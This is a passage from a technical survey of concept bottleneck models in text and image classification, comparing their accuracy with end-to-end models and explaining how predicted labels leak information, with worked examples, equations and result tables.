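| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.791 | 1.123 | 0.671 | 0.705 |

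These figures are dated, since much stronger language models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they still show which tasks suited the bottleneck design. On the sentiment datasets, the bottleneck and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 differ by three texts out of 750, which is far too few to matter. On the other tasks, the bottleneck trails by nearly 8 points on average. The largest gaps are on fake news and on sorting patents by field, where the bottleneck scored 0.464 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.604.

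The two small models are weak baselines. GPT-4 does all the text processing for the bottleneck, so beating BERT mostly shows that GPT-4 processes text better than BERT does after 250 training examples. The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative. On the six other tasks, GPT-4 scored 0.765 when asked for the decision directly, and the bottleneck scored 0.745, although it had learned its weights from far more examples. On sentiment, the bottleneck scored higher than GPT-4, but almost entirely because of one poetry dataset. On film and product reviews, the two were within a point of each other.

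Ludan and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by how well each one splits into separate questions. A restaurant review can praise the food and complain about the service, and each opinion can be judged without the other, so a weighted sum suits the task. In fake news detection, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, so the answer to one question changes what another answer means. A weighted sum can't represent this dependence because it gives each label a single weight.

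Another, simpler explanation is that GPT-4 couldn't measure the fake-news labels, and no decision layer can classify articles well from scores that are mostly noise. For the "fact checking" label, for example, GPT-4 had to judge, without being able to look anything up, whether the article's claims could be verified.

But DeBERTa couldn't look anything up either, and it scored 9 points higher than the bottleneck. It probably picked up differences in wording between the real and fake articles that none of the listed labels covered. If so, some of DeBERTa's extra accuracy came from patterns that might not hold for other articles.

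### Human checks of the labels

Three of the researchers judged the labels that GPT-4 had written for six of the datasets. They found 25 percent redundant, 15 percent leaky, 9 percent harder to judge than the task itself, 6 percent subjective and 1 percent irrelevant. They call a label leaky if it performs the task itself, as "overall restaurant quality" does in a model that predicts a restaurant's rating. Such a label may measure exactly what its name says, but it doesn't explain the rating, because it tells the reader only that a two-star restaurant had poor overall quality.

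The fake-news list has both common faults. When it already contained "misleading information", "misleading language" and "exaggerated claims in news title", GPT-4 proposed "misleading information in the title", which overlaps with them. Judging whether an article contains "misleading information", defined as false or misleading statements, is also close to judging whether the news is fake.

Leaky labels also inflate the accuracy figures. When Ludan and colleagues built the restaurant model five times from the same data, the squared errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. The two best runs both contained labels that gave away the rating, "dining experience" and "overall restaurant quality". Those two runs had an average error of 0.33, close to the fine-tuned GPT-3.5's 0.30, while the other three averaged 0.46. Five runs are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that without such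 labels, the model is noticeably less accurate relative to GPT-3.5 than the headline figures indicate.

The researchers also asked a pool of 98 students to score texts on the same labels. For restaurant reviews, GPT-4's scores agreed well with the students'. The median correlation across labels was 0.814, and on the median label the answers matched 89 percent of the time. For fake news, the median correlation was 0.317 and the answers matched 55 percent of the time. The fake-news labels were readable enough, but the students and GPT-4 often applied them differently.

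The list for SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference like MNLI, included labels that concerned only one of the two sentences, such as "hypothesis truthfulness". A label about the hypothesis alone helps on SNLI because of a known fault in the dataset, which often allows a classifier to guess the category without reading the premise, even though whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on both sentences. An end-to-end classifier can exploit the same fault, but a developer would need a special test to notice, whereas here the developer could find it by reading the list. The model still used the label, because the program accepts any label that improves the score on the training data.

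### Labels scored by similarity

Asking a language model about every label for every text becomes impractical for large datasets. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts, so asking about 476 labels for each would take more than 266 million questions. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a more efficient five-step method.

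They first write four typical features of each category, such as "overpriced" and "unappetizing food" for negative Yelp reviews, and ask ChatGPT to extend each list. The combined lists form the label set, which ranges from 208 to 476 labels across their four datasets.

In the second step, a sentence-embedding model turns each label and each text into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score of label $c_j$ for text $x$ is the product of the two vectors:

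$$S_j(x) = \mathcal{E}(c_j)\cdot\mathcal{E}(x)$$

These scores are rough, and the third step, which Sun and colleagues call automatic concept correction, changes them using the true category $y$ of each training text:

$$S'_j(x) = \begin{cases} S_j(x) & \text{if } S_j(x) > 0 \text{ and } c_j \text{ is on the list for category } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the fourth step, a label detector built on a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa learns to reproduce the corrected scores. Finally, a linear decision layer learns to predict the category from the detector's output, with a penalty that pushes most of the layer's weights to zero.

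Besides removing errors, the third step lets the decision influence the label detector through its training scores, which doesn't happen in ordinary sequential training. Suppose a customer writes that the lobster was wonderful but overpriced and gives the restaurant a good rating overall. "Overpriced" comes from the list for negative reviews, so its corrected score for this positive review is 0, even though the customer says the lobster was overpriced. A detector trained on such scores has to predict whether the review as a whole is negative, as well as detect complaints about price, because the target is 0 for every review that isn't negative.

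The third column of the table gives the accuracy of a comparison model that Sun and colleagues built from earlier designs, using a language model to label 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Similarity scores | Corrected scores | Labels from a language model | End-to-end RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.12 | 94.07 | 92.70 | 94.62 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 93.12 | 98.06 | 95.34 | 97.78 |
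| AG News (news topics) | 90.09 | 94.53 | 89.72 | 95.08 |
| DBpedia | 98.31 | 99.28 | 98.43 | 99.17 |

With corrected scores, the bottleneck is on average 0.2 points behind the end-to-end model. Without the correction, it is 3.8 points behind and scores lower than the comparison model on three of the four datasets. Almost all of the apparent success in closing the gap therefore comes from the correction, which uses the true category. Sun and colleagues present this as an improvement in label quality, but the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the labels predict the category better because the category helped to set them.

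On Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, the corrected bottleneck even outperformed the end-to-end version on Yelp, by 98.60 to 96.29 percent. This is probably due more to poor training of the end-to-end version than to the bottleneck, since the much smaller RoBERTa reached 97.78 percent on the same data without a bottleneck.

Sun and colleagues ran two human studies of what they call faithfulness. In the first, paid online workers saw a label with the five texts that activated it most strongly, and rated how well they matched from 1 to 5. The new model's labels averaged 4.12, against 2.75 for the comparison model's, although the two tied on film reviews at 3.47. In the second study, workers saw two models' explanations for the same decision, each listing the five labels that contributed most, and said which was better. About half of the answers favoured the new model, and fewer than 30 percent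 favoured the other.

The studies were small, with 20 questions each and three workers per question, and the first covered only the labels with the strongest activations. It is also unclear what the new model was compared with. The main text describes the comparison model from the table, but the appendix describes a baseline that picked random texts in the first study and random labels in the second, and outperforming random labels would be a modest achievement.

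The second study measures plausibility, because the workers judged how good the explanations looked and knew nothing about the model's computation. The first study comes closer to testing whether a label accurately describes what its detector responds to. But a detector that responds to "overpriced" only in negative reviews would easily pass this test, since its strongest examples would all be complaints about price.

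Some of the model's explanations for randomly chosen texts include irrelevant reasons. For a customer who complained that a 25-dollar haircut now cost 32 dollars, the five main reasons included "excessive fees", which fits, but also "excessive ads" and "no valet service". A happy restaurant customer's review activated "engaging podcasts". The irrelevant reasons still come from the list for the right category, as one would expect if the correction step had taught the detector to recognise the category first.

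In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues switched off the label "overpriced", which changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 Yelp reviews. A separate language model detected complaints about prices in 79 percent of them. It detected no clear price complaint in the other 564, even though their classification had also depended on the label. It may have missed complaints in some of these.

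### Shorter lists

A list of 476 labels is hard to read even if every label is accurate. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) tried to find the shortest list that is still sufficient for classification. Their method, CT-CBM, starts from a trained end-to-end classifier and a pool of candidate labels. To build the pool, a language model with 9 billion parameters can list the topics of each text. A program then groups similar topics, and the language model names each group.

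The method scores every candidate label for importance and for how easily it can be detected from the classifier's internal vectors. Both scores use a direction $\gamma(c)$, which is the average vector $f(x)$ of the texts that have label $c$ minus the average vector of those that don't. The importance $i(c)$ measures how closely the numbers that determine the classifier's decisions align with this direction. To calculate the second score, $g(c)$, the method projects each text's vector onto the direction, predicts that the label applies if the result is above the median, and compares these predictions with the annotations. The final score is the product $i(c)\times g(c)$, so an important label that is hard to detect can score lower than a less important one that is easy to detect.

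Using the median has a side effect. The program predicts that every label applies to half of the texts, however rare the label is. It measures success by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall $R$, the share of true cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a label applies to 40 percent of texts, perfect ranking gives $R=1$, $P=0.8$ and an F1 of 0.89. If it applies to 10 percent, perfect ranking gives only $P=0.2$ and an F1 of 0.33. In a classifier that moderates comments, the label "contains a threat" might well be rare and decisive, and it would get a low F1 even with perfect ranking.

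CT-CBM begins with enough labels to cover at least 99 percent of the training texts and then adds more in rounds. In each round, it trains one model that classifies texts from the labels alone and another that also has a side channel directly from the text's internal vector to the decision. It stops when the first model reaches at least 95 percent of the second one's performance, then discards the side channel and treats the list of labels as complete.

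The table compares the result with an end-to-end BERT and with the method of Sun and colleagues, labelled "similarity". The last two columns show how well each method detects its own labels, measured by F1 (0 to 100).

| Dataset | BERT, accuracy | CT-CBM, accuracy | Similarity, accuracy | CT-CBM, number of labels | Similarity, number of labels | CT-CBM, label F1 | Similarity, label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
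| AG News | 91.0 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 12 | 41 | 74.5 | 56.0 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 18 | 63 | 92.9 | 56.0 |
| Ledgar (contract clauses) | 95.6 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 13 | 78 | 80.2 | 47.7 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 15 | 57 | 62.3 | 29.2 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 92.7 | 91.4 | 14 | 68 | 84.5 | 29.8 |

On four of the five datasets, a classifier with about a dozen labels, few enough to read in full, comes within half a point of BERT or beats it. On the fifth, medical abstracts, it loses 6 points, or 2.6 when DeBERTa replaces BERT.

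The accuracy of the decisions is a poor guide to the accuracy of the labels. On film genres, the similarity method detects its labels with an F1 of only 29.8, yet its decisions are barely worse than BERT's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the similarity method, because Bhan and colleagues had to convert its graded scores to yes or no before checking them. But label and decision accuracy also diverge within CT-CBM. The candidates in the table come from the annotation procedure of Tan and colleagues. When CT-CBM uses its own cheaper procedure on AG News instead, label F1 falls from 74.5 to 52.1, while decision accuracy rises slightly, from 90.6 to 91.1.

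"Complete" here means only that adding a side channel would improve performance by no more than a few percent on data of the same kind. The list of 15 labels for medical abstracts passed this test, although the original BERT did clearly better. The outcome also depends on the stopping rule. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), scored the candidates differently and stopped when the side channel's share in the decision no longer fell. It ended with 10 or 13 labels for medical abstracts, depending on the source of the candidates.

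### Comparisons from 2026

Newer work uses newer language models, but often on the same datasets. For example, Ranjbar and colleagues use AG News to compare their system with that of Sun and colleagues.

*AnyBottle* also reports results on AG News, with Gemma-2-2B as its language model. The candidate labels are features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the language model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In each round, the program finds the texts on which the bottleneck differs most from an end-to-end classifier and adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference. The features are named only after selection ends. With about 94 features, the bottleneck reached 90.36 percent, 0.18 points below the end-to-end classifier.

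The size of that gap depends on which end-to-end model the bottleneck is compared with. The end-to-end classifier in *AnyBottle* sits on top of Gemma-2-2B, whose weights are frozen during training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model on AG News and reached 95.38 percent, 5 points above the bottleneck. The two studies may differ in other details, but a developer who can fine-tune the whole language model should expect to lose more than 0.18 points by using a bottleneck instead.

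*From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) sorts customer-service conversations by what the customer wants. A language model, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, proposed a set of named dimensions and scored every conversation from 0 to 4 on each, citing evidence. A logistic regression made the decision from these scores. The list of dimensions was revised once, guided by the regression's errors. With ten dimensions after the revision, the method classified 47 of 54 test conversations correctly, compared with 36 for a classifier based on word frequencies.

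This shows that a current language model can produce useful labels from only 60 training conversations. It doesn't show how the bottleneck affects accuracy, because Wang didn't ask the language model to name the customer's intent directly. The revised list also has the familiar weakness that two of its new dimensions, "refund lifecycle" and "requested service action", are close to the categories themselves. Three of the six categories were starting a refund, changing one and asking about its status.

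### What the accuracy cost depends on

The belief that bottlenecks reduce accuracy only a little began with image models. In Koh and colleagues' tests on grading knee x-rays, the jointly and sequentially trained bottlenecks both had an average error of 0.418, slightly better than the end-to-end model's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, the end-to-end model misidentified 17.5 percent and the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9 percent. Bottlenecks trained independently or sequentially misidentified about 24 percent.

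Later work on the bird photographs has made the small gap less reassuring. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote, even if a wing or a leg was hidden in a particular picture. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used the original annotations of each photograph, which agree with the majority labels only about 82 percent of the time. The best classifier they trained on these annotations alone, without the pictures, identified 37.5 percent of the birds, so a bottleneck that identifies 80 percent must be using information beyond these annotations.

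Combining the two studies gives a rough breakdown of the cost. Let $A_{\text{end}}$ be the accuracy of the end-to-end model, $A_{\text{bottle}}$ that of the jointly trained bottleneck, and $A_{\text{labels}}$ the accuracy that the annotated labels support on their own. In percentage points,

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{end}} - A_{\text{bottle}}}_{2.4} \;=\; \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{end}} - A_{\text{labels}}\right)}_{45.0} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{bottle}} - A_{\text{labels}}\right)}_{42.6}$$

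The bottleneck model loses little accuracy because its label scores contain information that the annotations don't. Deciding from the labels as annotated would lower accuracy by 45 points, and using the scores instead recovers nearly all of that. Some of the extra information is legitimate. Only one online worker annotated each photograph, so the annotations contain errors, and a score can record that a beak is slightly curved, while an annotation can only record whether it is curved. But when Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to small patches of the picture, so that a score for the beak couldn't depend on the whole bird, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent.

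Text classifiers lack a published breakdown of this kind, but the same two quantities apply. The first is the information the labels leave out. It is small when texts state their reasons openly and those reasons combine additively, as in restaurant reviews, and large when the decision depends on facts outside the text or on how the labels interact. Researchers disagree about which tasks belong in each group. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, conclude that bottlenecks suit topic classification better than sentiment, the opposite of what Ludan and colleagues found. Bailleux and colleagues rely mainly on DBpedia, where nearly every method scores above 98 percent and a label such as "the genus or family of plant" nearly names the category, so the dataset can show little difference between bottleneck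 and end-to-end models.

The second quantity is the information the scores carry beyond what their names describe. Developers have some control over it, because they can use the true category in setting the training targets, as Sun and colleagues do, or include labels that restate the question, as in the best restaurant runs. Either choice improves accuracy but makes the explanation less useful, so a comparison that reports only decision accuracy will favour the models that do this most.

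The amount of training data also matters. With 250 examples, Ludan and colleagues' bottleneck beat the fine-tuned DeBERTa on most tasks, because GPT-4 could already interpret reviews and training only had to fit a handful of weights. This advantage matters much less when the end-to-end model has half a million examples. Even a short list of labels can be too long for a very small dataset. With 50 restaurant reviews, the bottleneck improved until it had about five labels and then got worse, as GPT-4 proposed narrow labels, such as "menu misrepresentation", that happened to fit the few reviews it had seen.

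## When a predicted label carries more than its name says

Premise 2 is that each predicted label carries only the information its name describes. Checking the labels' accuracy doesn't test this, because a label's score can be on the correct side of 0.5 for every text and still contain other information. Most research on this leakage uses images or artificial data, but a text example small enough to calculate by hand shows how it works.

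### Counting the leak in bits

Suppose half of all comments contain an insult and half name a group, independently of each other, like two fair coins. The training data call a comment toxic if it does either. A label detector gives every comment an "insult" score:

| Comment contains | Insult score | Category in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| an insult and a group name | 0.9 | toxic |
| an insult only | 0.7 | toxic |
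| a group name only | 0.3 | toxic |
| neither | 0.1 | not toxic |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the predicted insult label is correct for every comment. But a decision layer can also use the insult score alone to classify every comment correctly as toxic or not, by calling everything above 0.2 toxic. This works because, among comments without an insult, the score is higher for those that name a group.

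Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin:

$$H(y) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Three quarters of the comments are toxic, so $H(y)$ is 0.811 bits. The mutual information $I(c;y) = H(y) - H(y\mid c)$ is the average amount by which learning $c$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$. If a comment contains an insult, it is certainly toxic, and no uncertainty remains. If it doesn't, the odds are even, and one bit remains. On average the true label leaves 0.5 bits, so it carries 0.311 bits about the decision. The score shows exactly which of the four kinds of comment it belongs to, so it carries all 0.811 bits. The leakage of a label is the difference:

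$$I(\hat c;y) - I(c;y) = 0.811 - 0.311 = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

This is leakage about the decision. Leakage between labels occurs when the score for one label reveals more about another label than the first label's true value does. In the example, knowing whether a comment contains an insult doesn't help predict whether it names a group, but the insult score fully reveals whether it does, so one full bit leaks. Only half of that bit helps predict the decision, because a group name affects the decision only when the comment contains no insult.

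The leak causes trouble as soon as someone uses the label. Suppose a comment names a group but insults nobody. The model gives it an insult score of 0.3 and classifies it as toxic. A moderator finds no insult and sets the score to 0. The decision changes to "not toxic", although she has only confirmed the model's prediction, since 0.3 already counts as "no insult" at the usual threshold.

Passing on hard labels removes the leak here, because cutting at 0.5 turns the four scores into two values that match the true label exactly. This depends on the detector making no mistakes. Suppose it wrongly marks as insults one in five of the comments that name a group without insulting anyone. The label is still 95 percent accurate, but every mistake falls on a toxic comment, so the hard label now carries 0.365 bits about the decision, 0.054 more than the true label. This leak is small, but a list with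 dozens of labels can contain many like it.

### Early demonstrations and later measures

Two papers from 2021, both summarised in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), first drew attention to the problem. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a score, and found that a detector can predict a label accurately while using features that don't belong to it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that a decision layer can get information from soft labels about other labels or about the decision itself. They also found that hard labels leak, though less than soft ones, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025).

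Parisini and colleagues turned the difference in bits into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the entropy of the decision and setting negative results to zero:

$$\text{CTL}_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_j;y) - I(c_j;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The insult score above gets $0.5/0.811 = 0.62$. A companion score does the same for leakage between labels.

A difference of this kind can miss a leak when the label is also inaccurate. For example, a label called "insult" might be 1 whenever a comment names a group and 0 otherwise. It carries 0.311 bits about the decision, the same as a true insult label, so its measured leakage is zero even though it has nothing to do with insults. The leakage score therefore needs to be read alongside label accuracy, which would reveal the problem here because the label is right only half the time.

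Makonnen and colleagues measure something else, namely how much the scores add for someone who already knows all the true labels:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

If "insult" is the only label on the list, this measure gives 0.5 bits for both the original score and the mislabelled one. If the list also includes "names a group", the true labels fully determine the decision, so the measure is zero however much the insult score leaks. It shows whether the scores carry information beyond all the listed labels together, while the measure of Parisini and colleagues shows whether a single score carries information beyond its own label.

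To estimate the conditional measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the decision from the true labels and another to predict it from the true labels and the scores, then compare their losses. They tested this mainly on artificial data with a known amount of leakage built in. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as they reduced the leakage, but some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a real quantity of information.

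Parisini and colleagues tested their measures on one artificial table of data and four sets of images, looking for pairs of models that seemed equally good by the usual checks. In one pair, which classified computer-generated pictures of 3D shapes, both models predicted the labels and the decision with an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers then replaced every predicted label with its true value. Since the predicted labels were already correct at the usual cutoff, this only rounded their scores to 0 or 1. The model trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ then did as well as a decision layer trained on the true labels. The model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell 67 percentage points short of that standard, because its decisions had relied on the exact values of the scores.

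Across eight sets of models, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, which relies on training small networks to predict each label from the scores of the others, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The new score is therefore a useful warning sign, but in some settings it explains only about a quarter of the variation between models.

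### Why training permits it

The usual loss on the labels trains each score to predict its label but does not penalise it for carrying other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, conclude from this that the design lacks a real bottleneck. The design limits how many scores reach the decision layer, but a single score with enough decimal places can distinguish a great many inputs. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire text and still predict its label well.

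To measure how much extra information the scores carry, they left some known properties of their pictures off the label list and tried to recover them from the scores. In MPI3D, a set of pictures of objects on a robot arm, the task was to name the object's shape, and one omitted property was its horizontal position. Beyond what the true labels revealed, an ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 28 percent of the uncertainty about this position. The internal numbers of an end-to-end model removed 35 percent, so the bottleneck had filtered out rather little. The scores also removed 7 percent of the uncertainty about vertical position, which had no bearing on the task, because training neither rewarded nor penalized keeping that information.

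Parisini and colleagues looked for the conditions that make leakage worse. One is a low weight $\lambda$ on the label loss, as the earlier example of the posted home address would suggest. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never to zero, and above roughly 10 the models either learned the task poorly or began to leak more again. Logits leaked more than probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ reduced their leakage less. Removing useful labels from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the decision still depended on the missing information and the remaining scores could carry it.

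A decision layer that is too simple for the rule had a similar effect, increasing leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. The distance condition of the welfare benefit, which no weighted sum of the true labels can express, shows how this can happen. With soft labels, a plain sum is enough:

| Applicant | "In-patient" score | "Within 50 miles" score | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in-patient, lives near | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | approve |
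| out-patient, lives far away | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | approve |
| in-patient, lives far away | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | refuse |
| out-patient, lives near | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 | refuse |

Both labels are correct for everyone at a cutoff of 0.5, and approving whenever the sum exceeds 0.8 always gives the right answer. The formula is simple, but the difficult part of the rule, combining the two conditions, now happens inside the label detector, where nobody can inspect it. A developer who chooses a weighted sum for transparency may therefore make the decision layer more transparent but the labels less so.

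### Labels that mean nothing

If label names matter to a model, replacing them with irrelevant ones should lower its accuracy. Wang and Paschke (2026) tested this in *Concept Flow Models*, using image classifiers built on CLIP. CLIP is a network that turns pictures and phrases into vectors of 512 numbers, so that a picture's vector resembles that of a phrase describing it. A label's score is the similarity between its vector and the picture's. As a control, they replaced the labels with random phrases from an English dictionary and refitted the decision layer. The chosen labels in the table come from LaBo, an earlier method in which a language model proposes labels for the task. Results are accuracies in percent.

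| Dataset | Number of labels | Random phrases | Chosen labels | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, in 100 categories) | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| CUB (bird species) | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 |

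On CIFAR-10, carefully chosen labels improve accuracy by less than 2 points over phrases picked at random from a dictionary. Accuracy with random phrases also rises as more are used, reaching 90 percent with 64 phrases and approaching that of the model without a bottleneck as the count nears 512. Birds are the exception, with a difference of 13 points. Even this difference doesn't prove that the scores measure what the phrases describe, because phrases about beaks and plumage may just separate birds better than random phrases do.

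Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, computed each "label" as a randomly weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, without using any phrases. On CIFAR-100, three published methods with real labels did only slightly better than random sums equal in number to those labels. The results were similar for CIFAR-10, birds and a set of artificial shapes. Here too, accuracy rose with the number of random labels until it came close to that of the network without a bottleneck.

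The reason is elementary algebra. Suppose everything useful in a network's internal vector comes down to two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and two random labels are

$$c_1 = 0.3u + 0.8v, \qquad c_2 = 0.9u - 0.2v$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

$$u = \frac{0.2c_1 + 0.8c_2}{0.78}, \qquad v = \frac{0.9c_1 - 0.3c_2}{0.78}$$

Both solutions are weighted sums of the labels. Any decision that is a weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ is therefore also a weighted sum of $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the decision layer will learn it in training. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the internal vectors vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random labels are almost certain to be enough to reconstruct them perfectly. Internal vectors usually vary in far fewer directions than they have entries, so the number of labels needed can be modest.

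High accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that the labels mean anything. A better test replaces the trained decision layer with the rule that follows from the labels' names. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with pictures of single shapes, where the colour, texture and shape determine which of 36 categories a picture belongs to. In one model, the detector had learned its labels from another program's annotations. The trained decision layer classified almost every picture correctly, but the correct rule, applied to the same scores, got only 4 percent right, when guessing would get about 3 percent. The scores were almost useless as measures of what the labels named, and the trained layer was accurate only because it had learned to decode them. The researchers treat such faulty labels as a separate problem from leakage, since a score can be wrong without carrying extra information,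 but the model's accuracy reveals neither problem.

### Leakage in text classifiers

The algebra applies to both text and pictures. In Sun and colleagues' text classifier, for instance, each similarity score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text. A developer can run the same control by replacing several hundred chosen labels with dictionary phrases and refitting the decision layer. If accuracy barely changes, the labels' names don't explain the decisions.

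Sun and colleagues' correction step can also cause leakage. Suppose that half of all reviews are negative, and that 40 percent of the negative reviews and 10 percent of the positive ones complain about prices. A true "overpriced" label then carries 0.09 bits of information about the category. The correction sets the label's training target to zero for every positive review, which raises this to 0.24 bits. A detector that reproduces these targets perfectly will leak the extra 0.15 bits, and converting its output to hard labels won't help, because the extra information is in the targets.

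Bhan and colleagues found that less accurate labels came with slightly more accurate decisions on news articles, which fits the same pattern. This result doesn't prove leakage, since labels with different names may also differ in how useful they are.

Ludan and colleagues called 15 percent of the labels leaky in a different sense, because those labels openly restate the decision. Their leakage in bits can therefore be zero. The model as a whole should leak relatively few bits, because GPT-4 scores each label without training on the ratings and can return only three values. But GPT-4 reads the whole review each time it scores a label. If a glowing review doesn't mention the atmosphere and GPT-4 still marks the atmosphere as positive, the reviewer's general mood has leaked into that label.

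### Remedies and their costs

Parisini and colleagues recommend that, before building a detector, developers fit several decision layers, from a weighted sum to a flexible network, to the annotators' own labels. If only the flexible layers do well, a weighted sum will encourage leakage. If none does, the set of labels is incomplete, and the developers should find more labels or accept that the task may not suit a bottleneck. The check takes little work if the texts have already been annotated.

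Hard labels are the simplest remedy for a model that already has a suitable list of labels. In the image experiments in Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), they reduced accuracy from 39.3 to 38.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 69.6 to 68.8 percent on CIFAR-10, and made no clear difference on birds. Accuracy can fall much further if the labels leave out information the decision depends on. On the robot-arm pictures, where the labels say little about an object's shape, Almudévar and colleagues found that an ordinary bottleneck identified the shape correctly 99.9 percent of the time, while two models with yes-or-no labels did so 24.2 percent of the time.

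How a model produces its hard labels also matters. Park's own model draws combinations of yes-or-no labels at random according to their predicted probabilities, then averages the resulting decisions. It accounts for which labels tend to occur together, and it reached 40.0 percent on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the soft version. Park reports that it doesn't leak, but in principle averaging can still let the soft score influence the decision. Suppose a decision layer gives "toxic" a probability of 1 when the insult label is yes and 0.4 when it is no. The average over many draws is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$ for an insult score of 0.1 and $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$ for a score of 0.3. With a final cut at one half, the decision again depends on the group name, although each draw passed on only a yes or a no. Turning the insult score into a label with a fixed cut at 0.5 avoids this.

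Independent training may leave extra information in the scores, but the decision layer is trained only on true labels, so it hasn't learned to decode that information. Sequential training doesn't give this protection. A detector trained only to find insults may still give slightly higher scores to comments that name groups, because they resemble insults, and a decision layer fitted to those scores will learn to set its threshold at 0.2. Parisini and colleagues note that sequentially trained models leak about as much as jointly trained ones. The drawback of independent training is the mismatch between the true labels used to train the decision layer and the predicted labels it receives in use.

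Using fewer labels limits how much of the internal vector the decision layer can reconstruct. Wang and Paschke keep the full list of labels but use fewer for each category by arranging the decision as a tree. Their model might first separate animals from vehicles using labels that distinguish those two, then use other labels to tell a cat from a dog. A flat model's explanation for one picture of a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the tree can't use once it has reached the animals. On CIFAR-10, the tree used about 7 labels per category instead of 57 and scored 91.6 percent with chosen labels, slightly better than the flat model. With random phrases it fell to 76.5 percent, so the choice of labels mattered much more. The gap was smaller on TinyImageNet, where the tree still used about 90 labels per category and scored 70.8 percent with chosen labels and 64.9 percent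 with random phrases.

Shortening the list of labels can also increase leakage. In the artificial data of Makonnen and colleagues, estimated leakage was generally higher with 50 labels than with 200. A shorter list has less room for hidden information, but it usually omits more of what the decision needs, which makes the model more likely to encode the missing information in the labels that remain. Removing labels is therefore safe only if the rest still provide enough information for the decision.

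Almudévar and colleagues attack the cause directly by adding a penalty to the joint loss:

$$\gamma \sum_j (\hat c_j - t_j)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if label } j \text{ is true} \\ -3 & \text{if it is false} \end{cases}$$

The scores here are logits, and the weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls the scores of all texts that contain an insult towards the same value, whether or not they also name a group. The method also adds random noise to each score, which hides small remaining differences. The table shows the effect on two sets of pictures. "Leak" is the percentage of uncertainty about the omitted properties that the scores remove beyond what the true labels reveal.

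| Penalty | MPI3D, leak | MPI3D, accuracy | CIFAR-10, leak | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 |
| low | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 |
| medium | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 |
| high | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 |

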